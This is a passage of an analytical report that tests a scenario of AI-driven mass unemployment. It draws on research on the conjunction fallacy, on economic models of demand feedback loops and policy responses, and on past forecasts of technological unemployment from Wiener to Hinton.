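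### Was the wording to blame?

*Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes the main objection to this research. In the 1990s, the psychologists Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer argued that participants had understood "probability" and "and" differently from the experimenters. In everyday English, an invitation to "friends and colleagues" includes anyone who is either a friend or a colleague. If "bank tellers and feminists" works the same way, it describes a larger group than "bank tellers", and a higher number is correct. Hertwig also claimed that the effect would disappear if experimenters asked for frequencies, such as how many people out of 100 fit a description.

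Some of Tversky and Kahneman's own results support the point about frequencies. When they asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group a higher figure. When they asked for the number of men out of 100 instead, 25% made the same mistake. The share fell to 11% among students who first estimated how many of the men were over 55.

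Hertwig and Kahneman then tested their disagreement together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and reported the results in *Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001). Asking for frequencies did not remove the effect by itself. But in one experiment without filler items, the unrelated descriptions that usually surround the important ones, the wording seemed to matter. Participants estimated that 21.4 of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers, and 30.4 were "bank tellers and feminists". With the clearer phrase "bank tellers and are feminists", the estimate was 21.8, almost the same as for bank tellers.

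That result did not hold up in a larger test. Chandrashekar and colleagues randomly assigned 1,032 online participants to four groups and also left out the filler items. The average estimates were 9.9 bank tellers, 18.8 "bank tellers and feminists" and 19.6 with the clearer phrase, so participants still gave the combined description a higher estimate, and the wording made no difference. The same participants also read about James, a rebellious college dropout from a family of artists. They estimated that 18.4 of 100 people like him were Republicans and 15.2 were Republicans and artists, so the effect did not appear in his case.

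The conjunction fallacy is therefore real, but how often people commit it depends heavily on the example. Costello and Watts (2017) note in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* that over 40 years of studies it has occurred in 80% or more of judgements about some events and very rarely in judgements about others. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that they had designed their problems to produce errors, so their percentages do not show how often people err in general. Those percentages also do not show how much a particular scenario has inflated its readers' estimates.

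Counting may mainly help people who can compare the two statements, which would make the results on frequencies easier to reconcile. The students in the health survey answered both questions, while the participants in the 2021 replication saw only one version. Readers of a scenario also usually see only one version, the detailed forecast.

### How splitting an outcome can raise or lower an estimate

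Tversky and Koehler (1994) showed in *Support Theory* that people's probability estimates depend on how an event is described. People give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to death from natural causes, although both descriptions cover the same deaths. Naming the causes, which Tversky and Koehler called unpacking, may raise the estimate by reminding people of possibilities they would otherwise have overlooked. Unpacking the alternative lowers the estimate, so a list of ways to avoid a crisis should make the crisis seem less likely.

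The psychologist Philip Tetlock found a similar effect in experts while studying the accuracy of political forecasts (summarised in Econlib 2006). Consultants often recommend imagining several detailed futures to cure overconfidence, so Tetlock had experts do this for the possible break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy. The probabilities they gave to all the possible outcomes added up to about 100% before the exercise, but the total for Canada averaged 158% afterwards. Tetlock explained that as the stories grew more specific, it became "increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus".

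The exercise also made the forecasts less accurate, because the experts raised their estimates for events that did not happen. It most affected specialists in the subject who were also "foxes", Tetlock's name for open-minded forecasters who don't rely on one big theory. "Hedgehogs", who do rely on one, usually forecast worse than foxes, but they avoided this error because they dismissed the odder stories. The loss of accuracy partly reflects how events turned out, since the exercise would have looked better if Canada had broken up. The 158% total is stronger evidence of a mistake, because probabilities that add up to more than 100% are wrong whatever happens.

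Some lists lower an estimate instead. *Diversity Effects in Probability Judgment* describes a 2004 study in which people gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" than to death from "a disease". The researchers thought that people focused on the unusual examples listed and neglected common diseases.

Putting a number on each item can have the same result. Karmarkar (2022) examined what happens when people see a separate probability for each cause of an event. Suppose an outcome can happen in five mutually exclusive ways, each with a probability of 8%. The total is 40%, but every number the reader sees is small. People who learn the probability of each pathway tend to judge the outcome less likely, which psychologists call the Unlikelihood Effect. In *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) tested whether people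 were misinterpreting the numbers. They also reanalysed the original experiments and found that a small group of people who gave extremely low answers accounted for much of the effect. Many readers may therefore be much less prone to this error than the averages suggest.

Those experiments concern alternative routes to one outcome, whereas the links of a cascade must all happen. The main risk of underestimating a cascade comes from multiplying its links' probabilities, which compounds small mistakes. Suppose the right probability for a seven-link chain is 30%, so the links average 84%. A reader who judges the story as a whole may go by how convincing a typical link is, and say 60% or 70%. The same reader could also arrive at 12%, which is too low, by rating every link ten percentage points too low and multiplying.

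People may not multiply probabilities even when they are given the numbers. *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with bags of ten poker chips. A single player won by drawing a blue chip from a bag that held two. A two-player team won only if both members drew blue, one from a bag with two blue chips and the other from a bag with eight. The single player had a 20% chance of winning and the team had 16%, but 29% of adults said the team would win. In a study of 76 adults, Marshall and Meins found that thinking aloud reduced conjunction fallacies about people's characters but not about chips. Slowing down may therefore help people judge a persuasive story, but they still need to calculate the probability.

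### Correcting for both errors

These experiments explain why a detailed scenario persuades people, but they are not evidence that the scenario is false. An accurate account of a future crisis would also contain vivid details and plausible causes.

One way to test a detailed scenario is to write down the shorter forecast it leaves out and ask which is the better bet. A bet on unemployment above 10% by mid-2028 wins whenever the complete 2028 scenario happens, and also if something other than AI causes the unemployment. A reader who still finds the full story likelier has made the error shown in the Linda problem. Counting imagined cases, starting with the broadest group, makes the error easier to see. Suppose unemployment passes 10% in 60 of 1,000 imagined versions of mid-2028, and AI layoffs are the main cause in 25 of those. Then at most 25 can also include losses spreading through insurers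 to mortgages.

Another check, suggested by Tetlock's result, is to estimate the alternatives as well and make the total 100%. A reader might give 24% to a severe recession caused mainly by AI layoffs, 18% to a severe recession with another cause, 42% to a mild recession and 66% to no recession. These add up to 150%, so dividing each by 1.5 gives 16%, 12%, 28% and 44%. The first figure may need a larger cut than the others, because it is the only outcome the reader has just read a detailed story about.

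A reader who has multiplied the probabilities of the links should also check whether the product is too low by comparing it with a direct estimate of the outcome's probability. If the product is 8% and the direct estimate is 40%, either could be wrong, and averaging them would hide the reason for the difference. Over seven links, 8% implies an average of about 70% per link and 40% implies about 88%. The reader can then look for the links that explain the difference, and ask what evidence about firms, workers, lenders or governments would justify the higher figure once the earlier links have happened.

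## Economic models: can the loop feed itself?

In links 4 and 5, lost wages reduce spending, and weak sales lead to more automation. The 2028 memo claims that this loop has "no natural brake". Whether that is true depends on how strong the feedback is, and several economic models published in 2026 help to show how strong it could get.

### Loop gain

Loop gain, or g, is the size of one round of a feedback loop divided by the size of the round before. If 100,000 AI layoffs reduce spending enough to cause another 30,000, g is 0.3. Those 30,000 cause 9,000 more, and so on. For each layoff in the first round, the total is

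T = 1 + g + g² + g³ + …

Multiplying T by g gives the same series without its first term, 1, so T − gT = 1 and T = 1/(1 − g). This holds only if g is below 1. Otherwise the rounds never shrink and the total grows without limit.

| Loop gain | First round | Second round | Tenth round | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100,000 | 30,000 | 2 | 143,000 |
| 0.9 | 100,000 | 90,000 | 39,000 | 1,000,000 |
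| 1.1 | 100,000 | 110,000 | 236,000 | No limit |

"No natural brake" therefore means that g stays at or above 1. That condition is hard to meet because each round has four steps, and some of the effect is lost at each. Layoffs reduce workers' income, lower income reduces their spending, lower spending reduces firms' sales, and lower sales lead to new layoffs. If 80% of the effect passes through each step, g is 0.8⁴, or 0.41, and all the later rounds together add only 69% to the first. The effect weakens because some laid-off workers find other work or collect benefits, and others live on savings. Part of the spending they cut would have gone on imports, and a firm with weak sales may cut its dividend before it cuts staff.

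A step can also amplify the effect, as when the memo's 2% fall in white-collar employment takes 3% to 4% off discretionary spending. If one step multiplies the effect by 1.75 and the other three pass on 80%, g is 0.9. (The memo's figure leaves out necessities, so the effect on total spending would be smaller.)

A loop that eventually dies out could still cause a severe recession if its gain (g) is as high as 0.9. Unemployment was 4.28% when the trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) replied to the memo, so a rate of 10.2% would mean about 10 million more people out of work. If g is 0.9, AI has to put 1 million people out of work directly to reach that total, and the loop adds the other 9 million. If g is 0.41, AI has to displace about 6 million directly.

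The memo may be right that a recession does not reverse improvements in AI, but this only shows that new first rounds of layoffs keep arriving. If AI displaces 100,000 people every quarter and g is 0.41, total layoffs rise towards 169,000 a quarter and stay there. This could produce a long slump, but not a spiral. Layoffs would accelerate if AI improved faster and faster, but the cause would be that improvement, not link 5.

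In *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, Chen (2026) modeled a race between automation and the creation of new work, and tried to derive the point at which displacement becomes explosive. The March version, since replaced, does not establish that point, because its printed equation implies that faster displacement makes the economy more stable, the opposite of its stated conclusion. Chen also makes the useful assumption that firms end up automating only about 48% of tasks, since some tasks are beyond AI and some firms never adopt it. With any such ceiling, even a loop with a gain above 1 eventually runs out of jobs to remove.

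### Why firms might automate too much

If mass layoffs would ruin their own customers, firms that see this coming might be expected to hold back. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, show why they might not. In their model, N identical firms each decide, once and at the same time, what share of their tasks to automate. Three quantities matter:

- s is the cost saving per automated task, which is the worker's wage minus the cost of the AI.
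- k is the integration cost. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, and once a firm has automated a share α of its tasks, fitting AI to the next one costs kα.
- ℓ is the demand lost per automated task. A displaced worker recovers part of the old wage through a new job or benefits, and ℓ is the share of the remaining loss that the worker would have spent on the industry's products.

The firms divide the industry's sales equally, so a firm that automates a task loses only ℓ/N in sales, and its rivals lose the rest. It keeps automating until the integration cost of the next task uses up what it gains, which happens when kα = s − ℓ/N. Each firm therefore automates a share

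α = (s − ℓ/N)/k.

If the firms could decide together, they would count all the lost demand and choose (s − ℓ)/k, which is lower whenever there is more than one firm.

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's example, AI costs 30% of the wage, so s is 0.70 of the wage. Displaced workers recover 30% of their pay and lose the other 70%. Workers spend half their income in the industry, so ℓ is 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.35 of the wage. If k equals the wage and there are very many firms, each firm automates 70% of its tasks, although 35% would be best for all of them. With seven firms, each automates 65%, and a monopolist would automate 35%.

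With the same numbers, firms gain little from automating. At 35% automation, profits rise by about 6% of the original wage bill. At 70%, lost sales and integration costs cancel the saving, so profits are no higher than before anyone automated. Workers' income falls by 25% in the first case and by 49% in the second. Knowing this would not change what a firm does, because automating 70% of its tasks is its best choice whatever its rivals do.

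This is a good argument that competition can push layoffs too far, which supports link 2 and part of link 4. It does not support link 5, because the gain from weak sales to further automation is zero in this model. The formula for α does not include the level of demand, so a firm whose sales had halved would automate the same share of its tasks. Each firm also chooses how much to automate only once, so it cannot respond to weak sales by automating more.

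Two of the paper's extensions would slow a spiral. If unemployment pushes wages down, s shrinks and firms automate less. If AI also raises output, firms automate partly to win customers from one another, and that incentive weakens as the market shrinks. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect layoffs in one industry to hurt others and produce "reinforcing demand spirals", but they leave that for future work. They also expect displaced workers to recover more of their income over time, as they retrain and new occupations appear.

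The demand loss depends on how much other people and firms spend. The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry. In a version without integration costs, demand stops falling once owners spend half their profits there (0.35 divided by 0.70). The model also leaves out the money that firms pay for AI, which becomes income for chip makers, builders and power companies.

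A less formal argument for link 5 comes from the newsletter Unpopular Front, which connects the paper with the economist James Crotty's idea of "competitively coerced investment". In such investment, a firm suspects that a technology is overpriced but buys it anyway, because it fears what will happen if a competitor buys it first. This fear could keep firms automating through a recession, but it would also drive them to automate in a boom. Link 5 requires falling sales to make firms automate faster than they otherwise would.

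### Does the money disappear?

The memo's phrase "Ghost GDP" drew the quickest objection. In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) pointed out that every dollar of output is, by definition, somebody's income. If labour's share of income falls from 56% to 46%, those ten points go to owners of capital, who spend some and save the rest. Citadel Securities made the same point from the spending side. GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government purchases and net exports, so it can't rise unless at least one of them does.

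This rules out a boom in measured output while every kind of spending collapses, but not a recession. When people spend less and firms produce less, as in the memo's recession, the accounts still balance at a lower level. A milder version of Ghost GDP is also possible. Chen defines it as the gap between output growth and wage income growth, which can be large even when the accounts are consistent.

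Reinvestment is a more serious objection. Albrecht notes that in the memo, consumer spending collapses while technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and that this investment is itself demand. But it would have to grow enough to offset the fall in consumer spending. Household spending makes up about two-thirds of US GDP, so a 3% fall takes away about 2% of GDP. Citadel Securities put AI investment at $650 billion, also about 2% of GDP, so that investment would have to double to fill the gap, with none of the extra money spent on imported chips.

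Firms also invest because they expect customers. Albrecht quotes another critic who said that AI investment makes sense only if people have the income to buy what AI produces. He uses this point against the memo, but it also weakens his own reply, since companies that expected a slump in consumption would have a reason to cancel their data centres. Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, says the AI boom supports demand because companies spend on buildings and equipment and households with rising share prices spend some of their gains. Bad news about AI profits could weaken both kinds of spending at once.

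### Cheaper goods and fixed debts

In *Good Things Are Good*, the journalist Josh Barro considers two married nurses who, like most workers in the scenario, have kept their jobs. Shopping agents have cut the couple's insurance bills, their holidays cost less, and if they buy a house, the commission for the buyer's agent is under 1% instead of 2.5% to 3%. They can spend the savings on a better holiday or a new kitchen, which creates work for people in other industries.

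Barro also finds a contradiction in the memo, which says that the gains go to the owners of computing power but describes savings for almost everybody else. If competition wipes out DoorDash's margins, for example, customers, drivers and restaurants share the money. This is a strong reply to the parts of the memo that count an intermediary's lost revenue as lost demand. If the nurses stop paying a travel agent and spend the money elsewhere, total spending does not change.

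The argument is weaker if the nurses are frightened. If they save 30 cents of each dollar because friends are losing their jobs, spending falls by 30 cents in the first round, even though the nurses are better off. Barro's example also leaves out lost wages. A company that replaces a $180,000 employee with a cheap AI agent may lower its prices, but that takes time, and until then its owners keep the savings.

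Albrecht also uses prices to answer the claim that the loop has no brake. When supply rises, prices fall and people buy more. The economist Tyler Cowen goes further and denies, in Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?*, that there would be such a problem. He argues that people would have remarkable new things to buy and that falling prices would make their money worth more. He adds that the AI companies' revenue would have to come from somebody, so prices must end up at a level that most people can afford.

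Cowen is right that AI companies cannot earn billions without customers, but that holds at any level of revenue, so it does not guarantee that the economy will produce all it could. Falling prices also hurt people in debt, as the economist Irving Fisher described in 1933. Suppose a household earns $10,000 a month and pays $3,000 on its mortgage. If wages and prices both fall by 20%, it earns $8,000 and still owes $3,000. The remaining $5,000 buys what $6,250 used to buy, so the household can afford 11% less than before, even though its wages have kept pace with prices. The lender gains what the household loses, but lenders usually spend less of an extra dollar than people with mortgages do. Lower prices therefore do much to limit the fall in spending by households with savings, but little or nothing for households with large debts.

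### The price of computing

Citadel Securities' most original argument is that the price of computing would limit automation. Replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more computing than firms now use, and the added demand would raise the price. Firms would stop replacing people in any task where AI came to cost more than a person. This limit would get stronger with each round of automation, as it must for the loop to die out.

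How soon rising AI prices would slow automation depends on how much cheaper AI is than workers at the start. The price of the memo's $200-a-month agent could rise 75-fold before the product manager on $180,000 a year became the cheaper choice. In the example from *The AI Layoff Trap*, where AI costs 30% of the wage, a little more than a threefold rise would make the worker cheaper. Smaller increases would also reduce automation. If the cost doubled to 60% of the wage, the saving would shrink to 40%, and firms would automate 40% of their tasks instead of 70%. Citadel Securities gives no figures for how far prices would rise. More data centres and more efficient models would limit the increase, so higher prices may delay displacement more than they prevent it.

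The price of computing matters for link 3 too. Albrecht argues that people will always have work because of comparative advantage, the principle that everyone should do the work that requires them to give up the least. He imagines an AI that is 100 times better than people at coding and 10 times better at caring for patients. To provide as much care as a person does in an hour, the AI gives up ten hours' worth of human coding, while the person gives up only one. More therefore gets done overall if people do the caring.

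But using AI for care takes it away from coding only if computing is scarce. If a hospital can cheaply buy enough computing for both jobs, it doesn't have to choose between them, and carers cannot charge much more than the AI costs. Albrecht accepts that wages may fall in tasks that AI does well. Comparative advantage is a good reason to expect that displaced workers will find something to do, but not that they will earn comparable pay, which is the subject of link 3.

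### How demand could still fall

The economics writer Noah Smith (2026), in *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, complained that the memo has no explicit macroeconomic model, so nobody can tell which assumptions produce the crash. He saw two "vaguely plausible" ways an AI boom could crash the economy, but thought both unlikely. One was a financial crisis caused by failing business models, which is similar to link 6. Smith's complaint is fair, but the lack of a model doesn't show that the mechanism is impossible, and other economists have built models in which demand falls.

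The simplest model comes from the economist Alex Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* In his example, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners of capital spend 20 cents. If workers receive 60% of income, average spending is 62 cents of each extra dollar. One person's spending is another's income, so this is also a loop, with a gain of 0.62. Output equals the spending that does not depend on income, here 38, divided by 1 − 0.62, or 100. Imas then lets AI cut workers' share of income to 5%. Prices fall by 30%, but people want only so much of each product, so the spending that does not depend on income rises only to 40. Average spending drops to 23.5 cents of each extra dollar, and output falls to about 52.

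Output can fall without an extreme drop in labour's share. If the share falls from 56% to 46%, as in the memo, output falls by 15% at the same spending rates, unless cheaper goods raise the spending that does not depend on income by 17%.

In Imas's example, the economy shrinks by almost half, yet the loop gain falls from 0.62 to 0.235, because moving income to people who spend little weakens the loop as well as lowering demand. The spending loop can't reach a gain of 1 on its own if people spend less than a dollar of each extra dollar they receive. An endless spiral therefore depends on link 5, and Imas's spending rates show how strong that link would have to be.

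Suppose firms lose $1 of sales and respond by cutting their payrolls by x dollars. Workers then spend 0.9x less. Everyone else's income changes by x − 1 dollars, because total income has fallen by exactly $1, and they spend 20% of that change. The next round's fall in spending is

g = 0.9x − 0.2(x − 1) = 0.2 + 0.7x.

If payrolls fall in proportion to labour's 56% share, g is 0.59. For g to reach 1, firms have to cut payrolls by $1.14 for every dollar of sales they lose. The fall in sales would then have to raise their profits or the income of their AI suppliers. The memo's typical company cuts its payroll by $30 million and spends $15 million more on AI. That would push g above 1 only if losing less than about $26 million in sales had caused the whole payroll cut. Layoffs the company would have made anyway, because AI had become good enough, do not count.

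This calculation leaves out taxes, benefits and imports, which all lower g, and falling investment by struggling firms, which raises it. Even so, it shows that anyone defending link 5 would have to show that a recession repeatedly makes firms cut their wage bills by more than they have lost in sales, not just that firms automate during recessions.

Imas himself thinks AI will probably not shrink the economy. He expects a gradual transition, new products that even rich people want, and political action before output falls. His simplest model also assumes that savings never become investment. Normally, when people save more, interest rates fall until firms borrow and invest the money. Demand collapses only if rates cannot fall far enough or firms see nothing worth investing in. In a second example, Imas includes investment and finds that it would have to rise from 15% of output to more than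 50% to prevent a slump.

*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) treats this problem more fully. Workers in its model spend everything they earn, while capitalists also like to accumulate wealth. AI raises the share of tasks that machines perform, and with it capital's share of income, from 40% to 43%. The economy could then produce 10% more, but actual output depends on the central bank.

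If the bank holds the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) constant, output falls. Since workers spend all their wages, capital's income has to equal what capitalists consume plus what firms invest. At a fixed interest rate that sum stays the same, so capital's income does too. That income is now a larger share of output, so output must be smaller. It falls to 40/43 of its old level, a drop of 7%, and workers' income falls by about 12%. For the memo's ten-point shift, the same rule gives a drop in output of 19%, not far from the 15% that Imas's spending rates imply. In both models the economy settles at a lower level, and the downturn does not keep accelerating.

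If the central bank instead does whatever is needed for full employment, the slump in Fornaro and Wolf's model becomes a boom. Output eventually rises by the full 10%, and workers' spending falls at first but ends up about 4.5% higher. The same technology can therefore lead to either result, and Fornaro and Wolf stress that they are not predicting a slump.

Taken together, these models and the replies to the memo suggest four conditions that make a lasting fall in demand more likely:

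- People who receive the profits spend much less of them than workers would have done, and investment doesn't make up the difference.
- Households and firms have large debts, fixed in dollars, that they can no longer afford.
- Interest rates are already near zero, or the central bank is unwilling to cut them.
- Benefits and other payments reach displaced workers slowly.

The first condition starts the fall in demand and debt makes it worse. The other two determine whether anyone stops it. None of the conditions requires AI to replace nearly all workers, although Citadel Securities lists "near-total labor substitution" among the requirements for a lasting contraction. In Fornaro and Wolf's example, a three-point change in labour's share does considerable damage when the central bank does not respond.

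### Government as a brake

Cowen and Smith both trust the usual policy tools. Cowen thinks the Federal Reserve could easily support demand during rapid AI progress, and Smith writes in his subtitle that if AI does crash the economy, "we know how to deal with it". Fornaro and Wolf agree that lower interest rates can turn a slump into a boom, but they see two difficulties.

One is inflation, although both Cowen and Citadel Securities expect AI to hold prices down. Automation reduces firms' demand for workers, so full employment may require lower real wages. Employers rarely cut nominal wages, so real wages fall mainly when prices rise. In Fornaro and Wolf's simulation, inflation rises at first, and higher productivity later brings it below target. A central bank that refused to accept the early inflation would have to keep interest rates high while people were losing their jobs. The problem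 is worst if AI replaces many workers but raises productivity only a little.

The other difficulty is that interest rates cannot fall far below zero. In the simulation, rates rise at first because firms invest heavily, then fall as investment slows and workers' weak spending holds down demand. When Fornaro and Wolf start with a real rate of only 0.5% on safe bonds, the central bank runs out of room to cut rates and unemployment persists. Cowen had already argued that such a trap requires miserable conditions for both investment and consumption. In the simulation, those conditions arrive after the investment boom, so strong AI investment today does not rule them out.

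Governments can also act directly, but different policies solve different problems. *The AI Layoff Trap* considers a tax on each automated task equal to the demand that other firms lose. In its example with very many firms, the tax would be 35% of the wage and would reduce automation from 70% to the jointly best level of 35%. A universal basic income would leave automation at 70%, but the payments would raise firms' sales, so it could help to prevent a recession even if it prevented no layoffs. Fornaro and Wolf prefer subsidies for employment, or lower taxes on it, because these both reduce firms' costs and support workers' incomes. Imas suggests a public investment fund that pays everyone a dividend, like Alaska's, with shares that people cannot sell.

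Most of these would need new laws, which according to link 7 would come too late. But when people lose their jobs, unemployment benefits rise and income tax bills fall without a vote in Congress. Both changes lower the loop gain from the first round, although the benefits are temporary and capped, so they replace little of a $180,000 salary.

Even late help can make a large difference. In the loop where one step multiplies the effect by 1.75 and the others pass on 80%, each layoff leads to a total of almost ten if there is no help. If a new programme replaces enough lost income to lower one of the 80% steps to 50% from the start, the loop gain g falls from 0.9 to 0.56 and the total falls to 2.3. If the programme starts only after the fourth round (about a year into the crisis, at three months per round), the total is 4.3. A year of argument in Congress is therefore not enough to support link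 7, which also requires that any help be too small to bring g well below 1 or arrive after most of the damage.

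## The historical record: past forecasts of mass unemployment

Warnings that machines will cause mass unemployment are much older than AI agents, and some describe the same loop of lost wages and weak sales as the 2028 memo. Enough time has passed to check several of them. For each, a reader can ask what the writer predicted and by when, what happened, and which of the seven links (or its nearest equivalent) failed.

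### Wiener's factory without employees

In August 1949 Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, wrote to Walter Reuther, head of the American car workers' union. A large company had asked Wiener for advice on automatic controls. His letter, *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (Wiener, 1949), described the machine he would have recommended: a small, cheap, fast computer that takes readings from photoelectric cells and thermometers, moves the shafts of other machines, and uses further sensors to check the result. He expected it to lead to "the factory without employees" and disastrous unemployment, and guessed the situation would become critical in "some ten to twenty years". He thought it might take only two years if a war forced industry to replace workers who had joined the military.

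War broke out in Korea the following June, and by 1953 unemployment was down to 2.9%. That war took far fewer workers than the Second World War had, so it was a poor test of the two-year forecast. The period covered by the longer forecast ended in 1969, when unemployment averaged 3.5%. Wiener was partly right about factories. According to *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, more than a million factory workers lost their jobs to the first wave of automation, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union. But the machines could do less than he expected. A sceptical article in The New York Review of Books cited a study of 36 industries, of which only 14 could possibly use computers to control production, and eight of those were already highly mechanised.

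### The Triple Revolution and the commission that answered it

On 22 March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), whose members included the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the chemist Linus Pauling, sent President Johnson a memorandum about three revolutions. One was "cybernation", the combination of computers with machines that regulate themselves. The committee described a loop much like links 4 and 5, in which people without work can buy little, so firms produce less and other workers lose their jobs.

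The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution concluded that a permanent jobless class was forming. It predicted that if automation spread through services, as many experts expected, the private sector would create no significant number of jobs "in coming years". It refused to be more exact about the pace, writing that no responsible observer would try. The committee's evidence was good by the standards of such forecasts. Output per hour had grown by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, faster than before, yet unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5%. Of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962, private industry had provided only about 200,000 "through its own efforts".

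In August 1964 Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress to study how technological change affected employment. Unemployment was then 5.1%, and it had fallen to 4.0% by the time the commission finished its report. *Technology and the American Economy* (1966) held that "technology eliminates jobs, not work", and attributed the fall in unemployment to faster economic growth. Unemployment stays level only if output grows as fast as output per hour and the labour force combined, minus any fall in working hours. From 1953 to 1960 output grew by 2.4% a year, which was 0.4 percentage points too slow to stop unemployment from rising. After 1960 output grew by more than 4.5% a year and unemployment fell.

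Link 4 therefore failed, along with link 3. The committee had written that it had proved impossible to raise demand fast enough, but tax cuts did so. Johnson had signed the main one a month before the memorandum arrived, so the warning did not prompt it. Spending on the Vietnam War also helped, so this is imperfect evidence of what peacetime policy can do. It is still strong evidence against the committee's view, because if machines had made millions of workers unnecessary, extra spending from any source would not have put them back to work so quickly.

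The commission's own projections were too optimistic. They assumed 3% unemployment in 1975, because the members believed that voters and officials would not let demand grow too slowly again. Unemployment averaged 8.5% that year, after an oil shock and a deep recession. Automation was not the cause, but the episode weakens the case for dismissing link 7 on the grounds that governments know how to support demand, since they already knew how in 1966.

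### Leontief's horses and Rifkin's book

The economist Wassily Leontief, who later won a Nobel Prize, thought the commission had asked the wrong question. Reviewing its report for The New York Review of Books in December 1966, he imagined a National (Horse) Commission meeting in 1907. Its staff would have seen decades of growth in the number of working horses and in the oats each one received, and would have projected further growth. Cars, lorries and tractors then replaced the horses. The commission might have recommended tax cuts and public spending, but no deficit could have saved the horses' jobs.

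Leontief repeatedly compared workers to horses over almost 20 years. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, Leontief (1979) expected pressure from unemployment to rise slowly but steadily, and the unemployment to persist even in a boom. In a 1983 essay, reprinted by the blog Fabius Maximus (2015), he argued that lower wages would only delay the replacement of workers, just as smaller oat rations might have delayed the replacement of horses by tractors. He also expected labour's share of national income to start falling, but he gave no dates for any of these predictions.

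Leontief seemed to be right for a while. *Automation and Job Loss* (Conversable Economist, 2016) recounts that he published the best-known version of his argument in September 1982, and that American unemployment stayed above 10% until the following June. But the rate later fell to 5.5% or lower in several periods, including the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. His warning about inequality was much more accurate, since the gap between incomes widened a good deal. His modelling was also less alarming than his metaphor. He and Faye Duchin traced what each industry buys from the others, and concluded in 1986 that automation need not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000.

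The decline in horse numbers is a poor precedent for a two-year crisis. Leontief put the number of horses at 20 million in 1910, and *Labor in the Second Machine Age*, by Brynjolfsson and McAfee, gives three million for 1960. The number fell by an average of less than 4% a year, even though horses could not retrain, move to another industry or vote. Leontief himself stressed the vote. He thought that what happened to horses could in principle happen to people, but that a democracy would never allow it, so his forecast always depended on something like link 7.

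Jeremy Rifkin, a writer on economics and technology, made the case again in *The End of Work* (1995). He argued that computers were eliminating jobs on farms, in factories and in offices at the same time, and that the new knowledge industries would employ too few people to make up for the losses. American unemployment fell from 5.6% in 1995 to 4.0% in 2000. Autor, Mindell and Reynolds (2020), who led an MIT task force on the future of work, found that automation had not radically changed the labour market and that developers had repeatedly pushed back their deadlines.

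### Hinton's radiologists

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. The website AI Forecast Ledger marks the forecast as missed in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026), an article in the conservative outlet Townhall, reports that by September 2026 Hinton had admitted he was wrong about the jobs. AI had made radiologists more productive without replacing them.

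This forecast is one of the most instructive because it is the narrowest. Hinton was right that AI would get much better at interpreting images, but he went wrong in moving from the task to the job (link 1 to link 2). Radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, carry out procedures and advise other doctors, and a hospital that can read scans more cheaply may order more of them.

### Two numbers that were not unemployment forecasts

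*The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of computerisation, the most quoted figure in this debate. With the help of machine-learning researchers, Frey and Osborne first labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not, based on descriptions of their tasks. They then fitted a statistical model to nine features of those occupations, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, and used it to estimate the probability of computerisation for each of 702 occupations. They classed occupations with a probability above 70% as high risk, and these employed 47% of workers.

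The 47% is an estimate of the share of workers in occupations that computers could probably take over. Frey and Osborne wrote that this might be possible in "perhaps a decade or two", and they did not estimate how many jobs would actually disappear. Their number bears only on link 1. It leaves out what automation costs, whether firms want it, what new jobs appear and what happens to demand, so low unemployment in 2023 does not refute it.

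In a 1930 essay, John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a hundred years people would work about 15 hours a week. He described "technological unemployment" as a temporary problem of adjustment on the way to a life of leisure. His forecast of hours will almost certainly be wrong, since American employees still average about 34 a week. Leontief noted that the factory week fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, but had hardly changed by 1977. Conversable Economist suggests that people went on working to pay for things that had not existed before, such as better medical care. Demand for these new things also created many of the jobs that Leontief and Rifkin did not foresee.

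### What the record can show

| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome | Links that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener, 1949: factories without employees, disastrous unemployment | 1959 to 1969 | 3.5% unemployment in 1969 | 1 and 3 |
| Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, 1964: a permanent jobless class | "Coming years" | 4.0% unemployment by early 1966 | 3 and 4 |
| Leontief, 1966 to 1983: steadily rising unemployment, a smaller share for labour | None | Unemployment fell, inequality rose | 3 |
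| Rifkin, 1995: too few new jobs to replace the old | None | 4.0% unemployment in 2000 | 3 |
| Hinton, 2016: no more need for new radiologists | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | Radiologists kept their jobs | 2 |

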